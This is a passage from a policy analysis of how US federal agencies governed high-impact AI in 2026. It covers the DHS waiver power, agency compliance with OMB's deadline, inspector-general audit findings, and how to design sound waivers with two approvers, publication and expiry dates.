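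Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that the officer can grant a waiver without an outside check by privacy or civil-rights staff, need not tell Congress or the public, and can leave the waiver in place indefinitely. A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thought any competent officer could write a justification that explained away a conflict.

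The condition probably protects some requirements more than others. If the officer waives one of OMB's minimum practices, such as the independent review, government-wide policy still requires written reasons, a report to OMB, a public summary and confirmation every year. No OMB procedure clearly applies when the officer waives a rule that exists only in the department's directive, as the ban on improper monitoring appears to, so Bowman's objection is strongest for those rules.

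The department's public position comes mainly from an ICE spokesperson, who said that ICE's use of AI is subject to the applicable governance, documentation and reporting requirements. ICE had just awarded a $125 million contract for services that would make it possible to monitor a million people. The spokesperson said the agency would check that any AI used under the contract was consistent with the directive. These statements do not explain why one official should be able to suspend the directive's prohibitions.

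It is fair to allow quick waivers of a testing or paperwork requirement, because no rule anticipates every case and an emergency may demand an exception within hours. This reasoning hardly applies to the monitoring ban, which covers only *improper* monitoring, so a lawful and necessary programme would not need a waiver. FedScoop did not report that the officer had used the waiver power.

The directive also tells DHS to share its AI models across its own agencies and the wider government. Bowman welcomed the possible gain in transparency but warned that one office could adopt a model that another had reviewed for a different mission. The chief privacy officer's duty has also narrowed, from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring only that it complies with them. This may make it harder for the officer to object when a model is gradually put to a new purpose but each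 use remains formally within the rules.

### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done. The results varied widely:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use |
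| Veterans Affairs | Reported compliance for 90 deployed uses, after withdrawing or retiring four |
| NASA | Said safeguards were in place for its one high-impact use, but listed the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact use and listed no appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for another use |
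| Energy | Reclassified two office assistants at a national laboratory as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory |

The deadline evidently had some effect, since several agencies withdrew or retired tools. It also gave agencies a reason to reclassify tools. A manager whose high-impact tool had no independent review could commission one, switch the tool off or change its category, and changing the category is the easiest of the three.

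Some reclassifications were probably correct. Energy's two tools were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, and an assistant that drafts emails is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But an official could also reject a complaint after reading the assistant's summary of it, so the new category is sound only if someone has checked how staff use the tool.

The Energy Department was also one of the few with a waiver in use. Its Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the requirement did not apply because the department had rated the tool as not high-impact. Waivers may be rare because the other exceptions require less.

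DHS posted its updated inventory in July, more than three months late, listing over 50 high-impact uses. FedScoop found that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a tool for identifying travellers without giving a reason, and had erased its earlier entries about safeguards. The department did explain why it downgraded another tool, a visa database, saying that it serves as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision. Because the department gave a reason, outsiders can dispute it, for example by pointing out that officers also use the tool's facial recognition to detect fraud.

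Not all of the changes weakened oversight. DHS upgraded one airport-screening tool to high-impact, and ICE retired a score it had used since 2019 to estimate whether immigrants would abscond. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) still concludes that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

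When FedScoop reported in April that DHS had posted no update, the department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the previous administration had introduced similar requirements in March 2024, which gave agencies two years to prepare.

### What the inspectors found

Agency inventories are self-reported. Inspectors general and GAO checked several of them in 2026 and often found that the reviews had not happened or nobody had recorded them.

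At the Department of Agriculture, inspectors chose eight AI uses that looked high-impact and asked for the analysis behind each classification. The technology office had not performed or documented the reviews, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). Of the department's 82 operational AI uses, 73 (89%) had started without the security authorisation that its rules require, and therefore without the second signature that other federal rules provide. The inspectors concluded that the department had put implementation ahead of its controls. The department accepted all four recommendations and promised a rule requiring an impact assessment for every AI use by the end of September.

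Inspectors examined the IRS's records for five uses of AI. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that only one had documents describing how staff tested the data. Managers said they had tested the data in every case. They may well be right, but an auditor can't confirm that without records. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact AI by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline.

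Reviewers also can't examine systems they don't know about. Agriculture compiles its inventory by asking staff once a year to report their own uses. GAO found that the IRS inventory omitted several AI tools that officials said were for building criminal cases. Another tool, which looks for possible insider threats, appeared there in June 2025, more than two and a half years after work on it began. IRS officials attributed some delays to changing definitions of what to include. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans, published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

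SBA also shows how much can depend on a manager's classification. Its inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot that used AI to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency had not convened its AI governance board, so lawyers and privacy officials had not met to consider the question. SBA accepted the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

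The most direct evidence about the push for speed comes from Veterans Affairs, where clinical staff used general chat tools without the safeguards that applied to a separate tool for drafting medical notes. According to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*, the inspector general concluded that "VA leaders’ emphasis on reducing barriers to innovation influenced oversight decisions". Leaders had compared the chat tools to a search engine, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because the tools combine information into new text. The VA Office of Inspector General recommended that the health service define which clinical uses are permissible. The department had reported compliance for 90 high-impact uses in April, so an agency can complete every entry on its list and still overlook tools it never listed.

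These findings do not give a failure rate for the whole government, because inspectors tend to look where they expect trouble and the samples were tiny. The push for speed is only one possible cause. GAO reports that one IRS research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, and a short-staffed office might skip paperwork under any policy. But the findings come from four agencies, and inspectors could not rely on any of the agencies' own accounts of their reviews.

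### What a sound exception needs

Some exceptions are worthwhile. Suppose the hypothetical agency has a model that finds underpaid housing-benefit claimants, and its only qualified reviewer is on leave until March. Waiting could cost people money during the winter, and the model would only decide whose award staff correct first. A waiver of the independent review might be sensible here, if the agency wrote it with care:

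| Part of the waiver | Weak version | Sound version |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement waived | "AI review requirements" | Independent review of the underpayment ranking |
| Reason | "Operational need" | No qualified reviewer until 1 March, and an estimate of how many people would stay underpaid |
| Approvers | Chief AI Officer | Chief AI Officer and an outside commissioner |
| Replacement safeguard | None | Staff check 200 random claims a month, and may not reduce or stop anyone's payment because of the ranking |
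| Publication | Internal file | Agency website, before the ranking starts |
| End | Until someone revokes it | 31 March, or at once if any of the five elements of scope changes |

The second approver should have separate responsibilities and a job that doesn't depend on the first approver's superior. At the error rates used earlier, one official would approve 30% of unsound waivers, while two judging independently would approve 9%. The two would also refuse 19% of sound waivers, compared with 10% for one official. That is tolerable because a refusal only means the ordinary rules apply. The inspector general would be a poor choice because that office would later have to audit its own decision.

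**The reasons** for a waiver should identify the obstacle and show why the agency could not remove it in time. OMB's phrase "unacceptable impediment" could cover anything from a hospital without a working system to a manager who would miss a savings target. The second approver should therefore ask what would happen if the agency waited, and reject the waiver if the only effect would be that savings arrive three months later.

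Publishing a waiver lets claimants, journalists and legislators object while it is still in effect. A detailed notice might weaken security by showing criminals which control is missing. In that case, the agency could disclose only that the waiver exists, how long it lasts and its legal basis, and send the full text to a legislative committee.

**An expiry date** keeps old waivers from accumulating. Suppose an agency grants ten waivers a year. If none expires, 50 will be in force after five years. If each lapses after six months unless renewed, and approvers renew half each time, the number settles at about ten. OMB's annual confirmation is weaker because the same official who granted the waiver confirms it, and the memorandum does not say that the waiver lapses if the official forgets to confirm it.

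The EU's AI Act has an exception with several of these features. Under Article 46, a national regulator can allow the use of a high-risk system for a limited time while the provider finishes its conformity assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In urgent cases the police may start using the system before they request permission, but if the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. Having to discard the results removes much of the incentive to invent an emergency. A benefits agency would also need to restore any payments it had stopped.

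Pilots and findings that a system is not high-impact should be subject to the same conditions as waivers, because managers will tend to choose whichever exception has the fewest requirements. If a waiver needs two approvers and a published reason while a pilot needs one certificate, the agency will have many pilots. Each pilot should have a closing date and a limit on the number of people involved. A tool that has been in ordinary use should not be able to become a pilot again. When an agency downgrades a system, it should keep the old safeguard entries next to the new explanation so an auditor can compare them.

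Prohibitions should be amended rather than waived, because an official who can lift a ban in a single case could permit exactly the use it was meant to stop. A department that decides a ban on some use of AI is too broad can propose new wording, explain the change and invite comments. This takes longer than a waiver, but the same rule then applies to everyone, and the department has to defend it in public.

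An agency can also have the software enforce the end date, as it can with dual authorization. The underpayment ranking would switch off on 31 March unless both approvers had entered a renewal from their own accounts. Staff would then go back to the old order of work. If the waiver was still worthwhile, somebody would quickly notice that it had lapsed and argue for renewing it.
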